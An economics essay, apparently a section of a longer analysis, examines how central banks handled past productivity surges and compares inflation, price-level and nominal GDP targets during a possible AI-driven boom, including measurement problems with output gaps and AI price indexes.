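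Greenspan didn't cut the rate, though people often cite this decision as a precedent for low interest rates during an AI boom. As inflation fell, the real rate rose to around 3 percent in 1997. Musalem adds that other forces were holding inflation down, including smaller budget deficits, expanding global trade and a recession in Asia that made commodities cheaper.

Al Broaddus, president of the Richmond Fed, thought even this policy was too loose. From May 1997 he argued that faster expected growth called for a higher real interest rate, and he voted against the majority in November and December 1997. As Wolman recounts, Broaddus conceded in May 1998 that the inflation he had predicted had not appeared, but he didn't change his view about interest rates.

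By 1999 his argument had more support. The Fed had cut its rate to 4.75 percent during the financial turmoil of late 1998, and demand was growing faster than productivity. Between June 1999 and May 2000 the Fed raised the rate six times, to 6.5 percent. The Harvard economist Jason Furman points out in *The real Greenspan lesson for Warsh on inflation* (2026) that core inflation started to rise in May 1999 and went up by about half a percentage point over the next year. This fits the Chicago Fed model's distinction between surprise productivity gains and expected ones.

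Technology shares began to collapse in March 2000. The Nasdaq had lost more than three quarters of its value by October 2002, and the economy went into a mild recession in 2001. Connolly (2026), in *Central Bankers Beware*, blames Greenspan for raising rates too little and too late. In this account, investment first pushed demand above supply, then stopped when the new capacity was ready, so demand fell just as supply increased. Spending was by then well above a 5 percent NGDP path, which supports Connolly's view that policy was too loose. But this doesn't show that tighter policy would have prevented the share boom, because investors had good reason to expect higher profits and no way of knowing how much higher.

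### Whether an implicit price-level target made the bet safe

Greenspan's policy could have raised inflation even if he was right about productivity, because firms that doubted him and expected the economy to overheat would have raised prices in advance. Professional forecasters did keep underestimating economic growth, yet they lowered their inflation forecasts. *Monetary Policy When Potential Output Is Uncertain* (Gorodnichenko and Shapiro, 2006; final version 2007) argues that this happened because people trusted the Fed to reverse any inflation it caused by mistake, much as it would under price-level targeting.

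Their model includes inflation targeting, price-level targeting and everything in between:

price gap now = δ × price gap last quarter + this quarter's inflation miss

If δ is zero, the central bank ignores past misses, as under inflation targeting, and if δ is one, it corrects them in full. The estimated δ is 0.36 for 1955–79 and 0.81 for 1982–2003. This implies that after a year the Fed would still have been trying to correct about 2 percent of a miss in the earlier period and about 44 percent in the later one. The estimated response of its interest rate to the price gap was also nine times as large in the later period.

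A separate test had a similar result. When consumer prices were 0.1 percent higher than forecasters expected, the price level later fell by 0.08 percent relative to the path it would otherwise have taken, mostly within a year. Gorodnichenko and Shapiro also counted words in speeches and writings. Greenspan talked about prices and price stability more than about inflation, whereas Ben Bernanke and the former Fed vice chair Alan Blinder talked more about inflation.

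This is the best historical evidence for price-level targeting during a productivity surge, but it is indirect. Gorodnichenko and Shapiro say only that the Fed behaved as if it had committed to a price-level target. They acknowledge that a central bank responding to unreliable data could follow a similar interest-rate rule, and that temporary errors in the price index would make prices seem to return to their path. Most importantly, Greenspan was right about productivity, so the Fed never had to reverse a large mistake. An ordinary inflation targeter would also have raised rates in 1999 and 2000.

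Cukierman and Lippi's *Endogenous Monetary Policy with Unobserved Potential Output* offers a simpler explanation for low inflation. When potential output rises a lot without policymakers noticing, monetary policy is likely to be too tight for some time. Greenspan noticed sooner than most, but he still kept the real rate around 3 percent. If this is right, inflation stayed low because policy was tighter than the Fed realised, whether or not people believed in a price-level commitment.

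### Low rates and the housing boom of 2002–04

After the crash, productivity growth picked up again and the Fed kept cutting its interest rate, which reached 1 percent in June 2003 and stayed there for a year. Selgin, Beckworth and Bahadir (2015), in *The productivity gap*, argue that the Fed should have raised its rate because faster productivity growth had raised r*. Instead, they say, the Fed took the low inflation that came with this growth as a reason to keep the rate down, and so fed the boom in housing and subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit records.

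One estimate of the neutral real interest rate is 2 percent plus the difference between expected and average growth in total factor productivity. By this estimate, the actual real rate was further below the neutral rate at the height of the housing boom than at any other time between 1970 and 2006. Over the same period, the gap between the two rates accounted for about 38 percent of the variation in housing starts, the number of new homes builders began.

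Records of the Fed's meetings support part of the argument. In December 2003 a senior staff economist told the committee that it could keep the federal funds rate below its equilibrium level until late 2006 without inflation rising. Earlier that year the Dallas Fed's president, Bob McTeer, had passed on a Texan's remark that low mortgage rates were like nicotine to the housing industry. Policymakers knew that monetary policy was loose, but they were more worried about deflation.

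Selgin and colleagues would have had the Fed follow this rule:

policy rate = neutral rate + (NGDP growth − 5%) + ½ × accumulated NGDP gap

The rule gives a rate of about 3.5 percent in mid-2003, when the actual rate was close to 1 percent, and about 6.5 percent in late 2004, when the actual rate was around 2 percent.

But much of that difference comes from the estimate of the neutral rate. In mid-2002 they put the real neutral rate at roughly 3 percent, or about 5 percent after adding expected inflation. If it was still about that high in mid-2003, weak spending was pulling the rule's rate down. According to current official figures, NGDP in 2003 was about 3.5 percent below a 5 percent path starting in 2000 and didn't catch up until around 2005. A central bank following that path alone would have wanted more spending in 2003. With a 4 percent path, it would have been almost on target in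 2003 and would have tightened during 2004.

Bernanke, then a Fed governor, agreed in a 2004 letter to Beckworth that deflation caused by rising supply was less likely to leave interest rates stuck at zero. But he wrote that the Fed was right to worry in 2003 because output was below potential. Unemployment reached 6.3 percent in June 2003.

The housing boom also had causes other than the Fed's low policy rate. Lenders relaxed their standards and sold risky mortgages on to investors around the world. Britain and Australia had housing booms even though their policy rates were much higher. In the 18 months after June 2004, the Fed raised its rate by more than three percentage points, yet the rate on a 30-year American mortgage hardly changed. House prices kept rising until 2006, about two years after the productivity surge had faded. Low rates probably made the boom bigger, particularly because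 many buyers had adjustable-rate loans, but seem unlikely to have been the main cause.

Even if Selgin and colleagues are right about interest rates, their case is mainly against a narrow form of inflation targeting. They find that the Taylor rule would also have required a higher rate after 2001, because it responds to the output gap as well as to inflation. A flexible inflation targeter who accounted for the rise in r* could have avoided much of the mistake.

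### How much three booms can prove

Asset booms followed all three surges, as critics of stable inflation would expect, but a new technology can raise both productivity and share prices whatever the central bank targets. Economists would need a similar surge under a different target to separate the effects of technology from those of monetary policy, and the Fed has never openly targeted either the price level or NGDP.

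Low interest rates also cannot explain all three booms, because the real rate was often around 4 percent in the 1920s and about 3 percent in 1997, but negative in 2003. The damage after each boom depended heavily on who had borrowed. The fall in technology shares hurt mostly shareholders and caused a mild recession, whereas the collapses after 1929 and 2006 brought down banks. This supports the argument for regulating debt directly, whichever of the three targets the central bank adopts.

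The three episodes are evidence that monetary policy can be too loose even when consumer price inflation is low, but they are much weaker evidence that prices should have fallen.

### How an AI surge compares

The boom that began in the mid-1990s lasted about eight years and left output per hour 14 percent above its earlier trend, according to Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*. An investor told Klein that the share prices of leading AI companies imply an extra 1.5 percentage points of productivity growth a year for five to ten years. That would leave output per hour 8 to 16 percent above trend, a gain similar to that of the 1990s boom. The worked example, with its three extra points a year, would produce a similar gain in five years.

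The order of events is less like 1996, when Greenspan saw gains that most people had not yet noticed. According to Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026), business leaders now take an AI surge for granted more than they ever did in the 1990s, and they are already investing on that basis. The gains from AI could still take a long time to arrive, as they did with electrification. Factories made their largest gains four decades after Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882.

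Consumers may also behave differently this time. They were extremely confident in 1999, but Connolly thinks fear of losing jobs to AI has now held back spending by ordinary households. That could let AI investment grow without overheating the economy. But private spending was still growing fast in the third quarter of 2026, so this fear wasn't yet doing much to restrain demand in the Fed's place.

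Greenspan's method gives mixed results for late 2026. Corporate profits were rising and hourly pay was growing more slowly than output per hour, as one would expect in a productivity boom. But core inflation had been falling when Greenspan made his 1996 decision, whereas in October 2026 it was at a three-year high of 3.3 percent. The real policy rate was only about half a percent, compared with around 3 percent in 1997. Klein therefore concludes that copying Greenspan would mean much higher interest rates, not cuts. A lower r* than in the 1990s would justify some of the gap in real rates, but the 1996 decision is a poor precedent for cutting rates while inflation is well above target.

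## Whether a central bank could hit each target in real time

In 1996 Greenspan judged productivity better than the official figures did, but a central bank can't count on repeating this. How much misjudging productivity matters depends on what the bank needs to know to hit its target. A bank with an inflation target needs a forecast of inflation a year or two ahead, and most rules for setting its interest rate also use r* and the output gap. A bank with a price-level target needs the same information and a starting date for the path. A bank with an NGDP target needs a forecast of total spending and must decide in advance how fast spending should grow. It still needs some idea of r*, because it uses the same interest rate to steer spending.

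### How wrong the output gap can be

When output grows by 5 percent after years of 2 percent growth, either firms are straining their capacity or capacity has grown. A central bank can't tell which from that year's figures, but it usually can once it has figures for the next few years.

Orphanides and van Norden (2001), in *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, measured how much this hindsight matters. They applied eight statistical methods to the American output data available in each quarter from 1965 to 1997, and then to the data available in 2000. The revisions to the estimated output gap were about as large as the gap itself and lasted for years. The Fed staff's estimates did no better. For the 1980s and early 1990s, the typical revision was 2.84 percentage points, while the gap typically varied by 2.44 points. Under the 1993 Taylor rule, a 2.84-point error in the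 gap moves the interest rate by 1.4 points.

Better statistics would solve only part of the problem. Revisions to output data caused some of the errors, but most came from unreliable estimates of the trend at the end of the sample. Methods that also used inflation to estimate the output gap were no more reliable. *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates*, a companion paper by Orphanides and van Norden, found that many gap measures seem to predict inflation well in hindsight, but much less well with the data available at the time. Replacing the gap with an inflation forecast therefore doesn't help much if the forecast relies on the gap.

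More recent estimates look less biased, but not much more precise. According to *The Federal Reserve's output gap*, the Fed's estimates no longer err in one direction, as they tended to in the 1980s, but the revisions are still as large as the gap itself.

These errors are likely to be worst when productivity changes course. When American productivity growth slowed in the 1970s, the Fed overestimated capacity. Orphanides calculates that a Taylor rule using the estimates of the time would have produced roughly the same loose policy that the Fed followed. In an AI surge, the Fed would instead underestimate capacity and make policy too tight. Economists still disagree about whether such a surge has begun. In the Fed staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far and that the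 recent pickup probably has older causes.

### Price indexes when quality changes quickly

An inflation target also depends on a price index, and AI makes prices harder to measure. Suppose total spending grows by 4 percent, and 5 percent of all spending goes to software and AI services. Their subscription prices don't change, but AI makes the products 25 percent more useful, so their quality-adjusted price falls by 20 percent. Other prices rise by about 3.2 percent.

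| | Statisticians count the improvement | Statisticians miss it |
|---|---|---|
| NGDP growth | 4% | 4% |
| Inflation | 2% | 3% |
| Real growth | 2% | 1% |
| Distance from a 2% inflation target | 0 | 1 point too high |
| Distance from a 4% NGDP path | 0 | 0 |

A bank that applied the 1993 Taylor rule to the second column would set its interest rate 1.5 percentage points too high, or 1 point too high if it also thought output had fallen 1 percent below potential. A bank with an NGDP target would do nothing in either case.

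The error is more serious under a price-level target because it accumulates. If statisticians missed one percentage point of improvement every year for five years, a bank that kept the published index on its path would leave the true price level about 5 percent below that path.

Something like this happened in the United States in the winter of 2025–26. *Measurement of "Computer Software and Accessories" Inflation* (Barbarino, Diercks and Miran, 2026) examines a category that makes up only 1.2 percent of the core PCE basket. Its price index had fallen by about 5 percent a year for 25 years, then rose at an annual rate of 73 percent between November and March. That added two thirds of a percentage point to core inflation, which ran at an annual rate of 4.4 percent over those months.

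Part of the rise came from a mismatch. The Bureau of Economic Analysis borrows the index from the consumer price index, where the category includes flash drives, but the PCE category does not include them. Flash drive prices had gone up by about 70 percent, largely because data centres were buying so much memory. Another part of the rise probably came from unmeasured improvements in quality. Statisticians compare the price of the same product from month to month and use discounts on old versions to estimate how much better the new ones are. This works poorly for a subscription that the seller improves continuously. Fortune (2026) reports that Intuit raised the price of its QuickBooks accounting software by 45 percent, and that Goldman Sachs found such increases entering the inflation figures with no allowance for added AI features. Barbarino and his co-authors estimate that correcting the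 mismatch and making one plausible allowance for quality would remove well over half of the category's rise.

A boom in AI shares can also distort the index. If an adviser charged 1 percent of a portfolio and the portfolio gained 20 percent, the old PCE method recorded the price of advice as rising 20 percent. According to Axios' *Measurement tweaks will make inflation data look better* (2026), the Bureau planned to change its treatment of investment advice, software and legal services in September, and analysts expected this to lower measured core inflation by about 0.2 percentage points.

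There is no agreed way to adjust for the quality of AI itself. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracks the listed prices of AI models from January 2025 to July 2026. Comparing each model only with itself gives a price fall of about 7 percent a year, because sellers seldom change the price of an existing model. Adjusting for scores on standard tests gives about 40 percent, because new models do more at similar prices. Other reasonable treatments of the same data give 29 to 59 percent, and the price of a completed task may not have fallen at all. Korinek and McKelvey, who track the cheapest model at each level of performance, get 94 percent.

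American spending on AI computing was an estimated $219 billion in 2025, or about 0.7 percent of GDP. If AI had that weight in a price index, a 7 percent fall in AI prices would lower inflation by 0.05 percentage points, and a 94 percent fall would lower it by about 0.7 points. The actual effect is smaller because firms buy most AI services as inputs to other products, but the weight is growing quickly.

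Supporters of inflation targeting have two good replies. First, a constant measurement error does little harm because the bank can allow for it when choosing its target; only a change in the error is misleading. Second, in the models behind inflation targeting, inflation does damage by leaving posted prices out of date. A firm that keeps its subscription at $20 while improving the product has no outdated price to correct, so the unadjusted index may be the better guide for monetary policy. The second reply doesn't apply to flash drives or advisers' fees.

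### A trial of NGDP against the Taylor rule

Some economists doubt that an NGDP target avoids the output gap at all. Economics One's *MacroMania on Nominal GDP Targeting and the Taylor Rule* (2013) describes a derivation by the economist David Andolfatto, who showed that a simple NGDP rule is algebraically a Taylor rule with different weights. In percentage terms,

NGDP gap = price-level gap + (real output − real output assumed in the path)

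In the working-paper version of *Nominal GDP Targeting and the Taylor Rule on an Even Playing Field*, Beckworth and Hendrickson (2016) reply that the algebra leaves out what the bank has to know. The bank can observe the left-hand side without estimating either term on the right. They also find that the Fed's errors in forecasting NGDP growth soon disappeared, while its errors about the output gap persisted.

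They built these errors into a New Keynesian model and fitted it to American data for 1987–2007. Misjudgements of the gap explained up to 13 percent of its fluctuations. They then simulated four rules. The figures are standard deviations, so smaller numbers mean a steadier economy.

| Rule | Output gap, % | Inflation, % |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor rule, bank knows the gap | 3.57 | 1.15 |
| Taylor rule, bank misjudges the gap | 3.64 | 1.25 |
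| Taylor rule using the change in output instead of the gap | 3.76 | 1.26 |
| NGDP growth rule | 3.60 | 0.95 |

The published article, Beckworth and Hendrickson (2020), keeps the 13 percent figure.

Inflation is about a quarter steadier under the NGDP rule than under a Taylor rule with a misjudged gap, but the output gap is about equally steady under both. The averages come from only 200 simulated quarters, so the difference between 3.60 and 3.64 for the output gap could easily be chance. For inflation, the NGDP rule beats the Taylor rule by 0.20 points even when the bank knows the gap perfectly. Misjudging the gap adds another 0.10, so better information explains only a third of the gain.

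The model may understate the problem an AI surge would cause. Its central bank learns the true gap after one quarter, whereas real central banks may wait years, and half of a typical productivity gain in the model fades within three quarters. The simulated rule responds to NGDP growth and doesn't make up for past misses, so the results don't show how a level target would perform.

### Late and revised figures

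Statisticians publish the consumer price index every month and rarely revise it much, whereas they publish NGDP every quarter and revise it afterwards. If the price figures hadn't changed, the upward revision to US real growth in the third quarter of 2026 would have raised the level of NGDP by about 0.2 percent.

Revisions matter more for a level target, because the bank has to correct the misses they reveal. Suppose spending seems to be on its path, but a later revision shows that it is 1 percent too high. A bank with a growth target can keep aiming for 4 percent growth, while a bank with a level target has to hold growth to about 3 percent for a year. A revision that raises the whole series by the same percentage, including the path's first year, requires no correction if the bank raises the path equally.

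Sumner considers these problems manageable. The bank would aim at NGDP one or two years ahead, so a three-month delay in the figures would matter little. It could average NGDP with gross domestic income, which measures the same total using different data on incomes. He also expects AI to improve real-time estimates. Ireland, in the session that Levy introduced, thinks quarterly data might help by stopping the Fed from overreacting to monthly noise. He cites the Fed's half-point rate cut in September 2024, which followed signs of labour-market weakness that did not materialise.

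The strongest argument for tolerating poor NGDP data is that spending responds to policy more directly than inflation does. If spending and output both fall 1 percent short, NGDP is 1 percent below target. By the Bank of Canada's estimates, inflation would drop by only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary monthly noise.

### Choosing the path and when to change it

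The starting date can matter as much as the growth rate. By mid-2025, American NGDP was roughly 12 percent above a path growing 4 percent a year from the end of 2019. If the Fed had adopted that path then, it would have had to hold total spending constant for about three years to return to it. In practice, it would have to start the path from a later date and accept the excess.

It makes sense to adjust a nominal GDP path for population, which changes slowly and predictably. Suppose growth in hours worked falls from 0.5 percent a year to −0.5 percent because fewer people reach working age. If the path stays at 4 percent, inflation rises from 2 to 3 percent and annual raises go from 3.5 to 4.5 percent, although workers are no more productive. Even supporters of falling prices have no reason to want this. Adjusting the path for hours worked would be dangerous in an AI transition, because if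 people lost their jobs to AI, the bank would respond to the fall in hours by aiming for less spending.

Adjusting for productivity again requires an estimate of potential output, which the target was supposed to avoid. A bank could limit discretion with a mechanical rule, for example by setting the path's growth each year at 2 percent plus average real growth over the previous ten years. In a five-year surge of 5 percent growth, that would give inflation of about −1 percent in the first year and slightly above zero in the fifth. But the average would stay high after the surge ended, and inflation would be about 3.5 percent for the next six years. A fixed path avoids that, but markthegraph objects that it commits the bank to an old guess about growth.

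### Expected paths and NGDP futures

Beckworth has proposed a benchmark that needs no starting date. He compares actual NGDP with the level that forecasters expected, averaged over the forecasts they made during the previous five years. People sign loans and wage contracts based on such expectations, so the gap indicates how far their money incomes have departed from their plans. If spending jumped by 5 percent and forecasters adjusted at once, the gap would start at 5 percent, halve after two and a half years and disappear after five. The bank would therefore correct recent misses and gradually disregard older ones. The benchmark's weakness is that it moves with expectations. If everybody came to expect spending growth of 7 percent because of AI, or because they had stopped trusting the bank, the gap would eventually close even though spending was still growing at 7 percent.

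Sumner would also like investors to trade futures contracts linked to NGDP, as they already do with consumer prices. A contract might pay $1 for each $1 billion of NGDP in a given quarter next year. If its price implied NGDP 2 percent above the target path, the bank would tighten without having to decide whether AI was raising prices or output. Traders might also notice a change in NGDP before official forecasters did.

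NGDP futures might sell for less than the NGDP that traders expected, because investors dislike assets that lose value in a recession, when they are already poorer. If the discount were half a percent, a bank that treated the price as a forecast would aim half a percent too high. The bank would also learn little from the price if traders trusted it to hit its target, because the contract would then trade at the target whatever was happening to the economy. Fed chairman Warsh (2026) mentions a related difficulty in *In Our Time*, citing evidence that market expectations are too slow to move away from the Fed's published projections.

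### Free and self-produced services

Measuring spending in dollars avoids the quality problem, but it misses activity that nobody pays for. If a household that used to pay an accountant $500 does its taxes with a $20 AI subscription instead, NGDP falls by $480 unless the household spends the savings on something else, even though the household is no worse off.

If enough households did this and saved the difference, a bank with an NGDP target would ease until other spending had replaced the lost $480. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the accountant finds other paid work. If he does, the extra spending buys his new output and helps keep money incomes in line with debts. If he retires or can't find work, the same spending is spread over fewer goods and raises their prices. Price indexes also handle free services badly, so this problem doesn't clearly favor an inflation target.

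AI that firms build for their own use causes a similar problem. Brookings notes that statisticians often value such assets at cost. If a firm doubles the usefulness of its own model at no extra cost, the gain shows up in neither NGDP nor measured real output until the firm sells more or charges less.

### Changing the target in mid-boom

The timing of a switch determines who loses from it. Borrowers and lenders who signed loans before the surge expected money income per hour worked to grow by about 3.5 percent a year, and the 4 percent NGDP path delivers that. But if the surge begins under an inflation target and people come to expect annual raises of 6.6 percent before the bank adopts the 4 percent path, total spending five years after the switch is 14 percent lower than they expected. A loan payment that a typical borrower expected to take 20 percent of income then takes 23 percent.

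If r* rises one for one with growth, the switch lowers the neutral nominal interest rate from 6 to 3 percent, so American homeowners could limit their losses by refinancing into cheaper mortgages. Companies and governments that have issued long-term bonds mostly couldn't do the same. Leaving aside new borrowing, a government debt equal to a year's GDP would shrink to 71 percent of GDP in five years under the inflation target, but only to 82 percent on the NGDP path. A central bank could reduce these losses by announcing the change years ahead, or by starting the path at the growth rate people expected and lowering that rate by half a percentage point a year.

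A switch can also look like an excuse. If, after years of above-target inflation, the Fed started a new path from current spending and let it grow by 7 percent a year based on AI forecasts, it would not have to make up for its past misses and would have room to cut interest rates. With a 4 percent path it would have to tighten, since spending was already growing faster than that. The public would more readily believe that the Fed had changed its target on principle if the new target required higher rates.

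The reaction to the new price measures shows how easily such changes arouse suspicion. Axios judged them entirely defensible on technical grounds, but noted that they would make inflation look better at a time when President Trump was demanding rate cuts and had recently dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Warsh has tried to keep the Fed's review separate from such pressures, saying in August that its task forces would report later and have no bearing on current interest-rate decisions.

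Sumner argues that the Fed wouldn't need a new law to target nominal GDP, because Congress asked for stable prices and high employment and didn't specify 2 percent inflation. This argument is easier to defend in normal times, when a 4 percent growth path gives inflation of about 2 percent. If prices fell by 1 percent a year for five years, members of Congress could reasonably object that they weren't stable. Sumner thinks most people regard 2 percent as a ceiling and would welcome lower inflation, though this may be truer of shoppers than of people with large debts.

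### Smaller changes to the present target

Central banks could get some of these benefits without a new regime. The easiest step is the NGDP cross-check that Beckworth suggested. Ireland points out that a single Fed official could start using it in speeches without waiting for colleagues to agree. If inflation were 2 percent and spending growth 7 percent, the official would have to explain which capacity gains justified the difference. But the cross-check would not constrain the committee if it could always answer that potential growth has risen.

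A wider inflation range would let AI lower inflation without forcing the central bank to respond. With real growth of 5 percent, a range of 1 to 3 percent would allow spending growth of as little as 6 percent instead of 7, and a range of 0 to 3 percent would allow 5 percent, only a point more than the fixed NGDP path. The bank wouldn't need to measure the surge exactly, and inflation of zero would raise the real burden of debts less than inflation of −1 percent. But inflation expectations would be less firmly anchored, because firms and workers would have to guess where in the range inflation would settle. A government that wanted low interest rates could also press the bank to aim for the top. The bank could reduce that risk by stating in advance that it would use the lower half of the range only when unit labour costs were falling and spending was growing at least as fast as before the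 surge.

Flexible inflation targeting requires no announcement. In a long surge, though, the bank would have to keep extending its deadline for returning inflation to 2 percent, and people would have no published path for judging whether it was being patient or had lost control.
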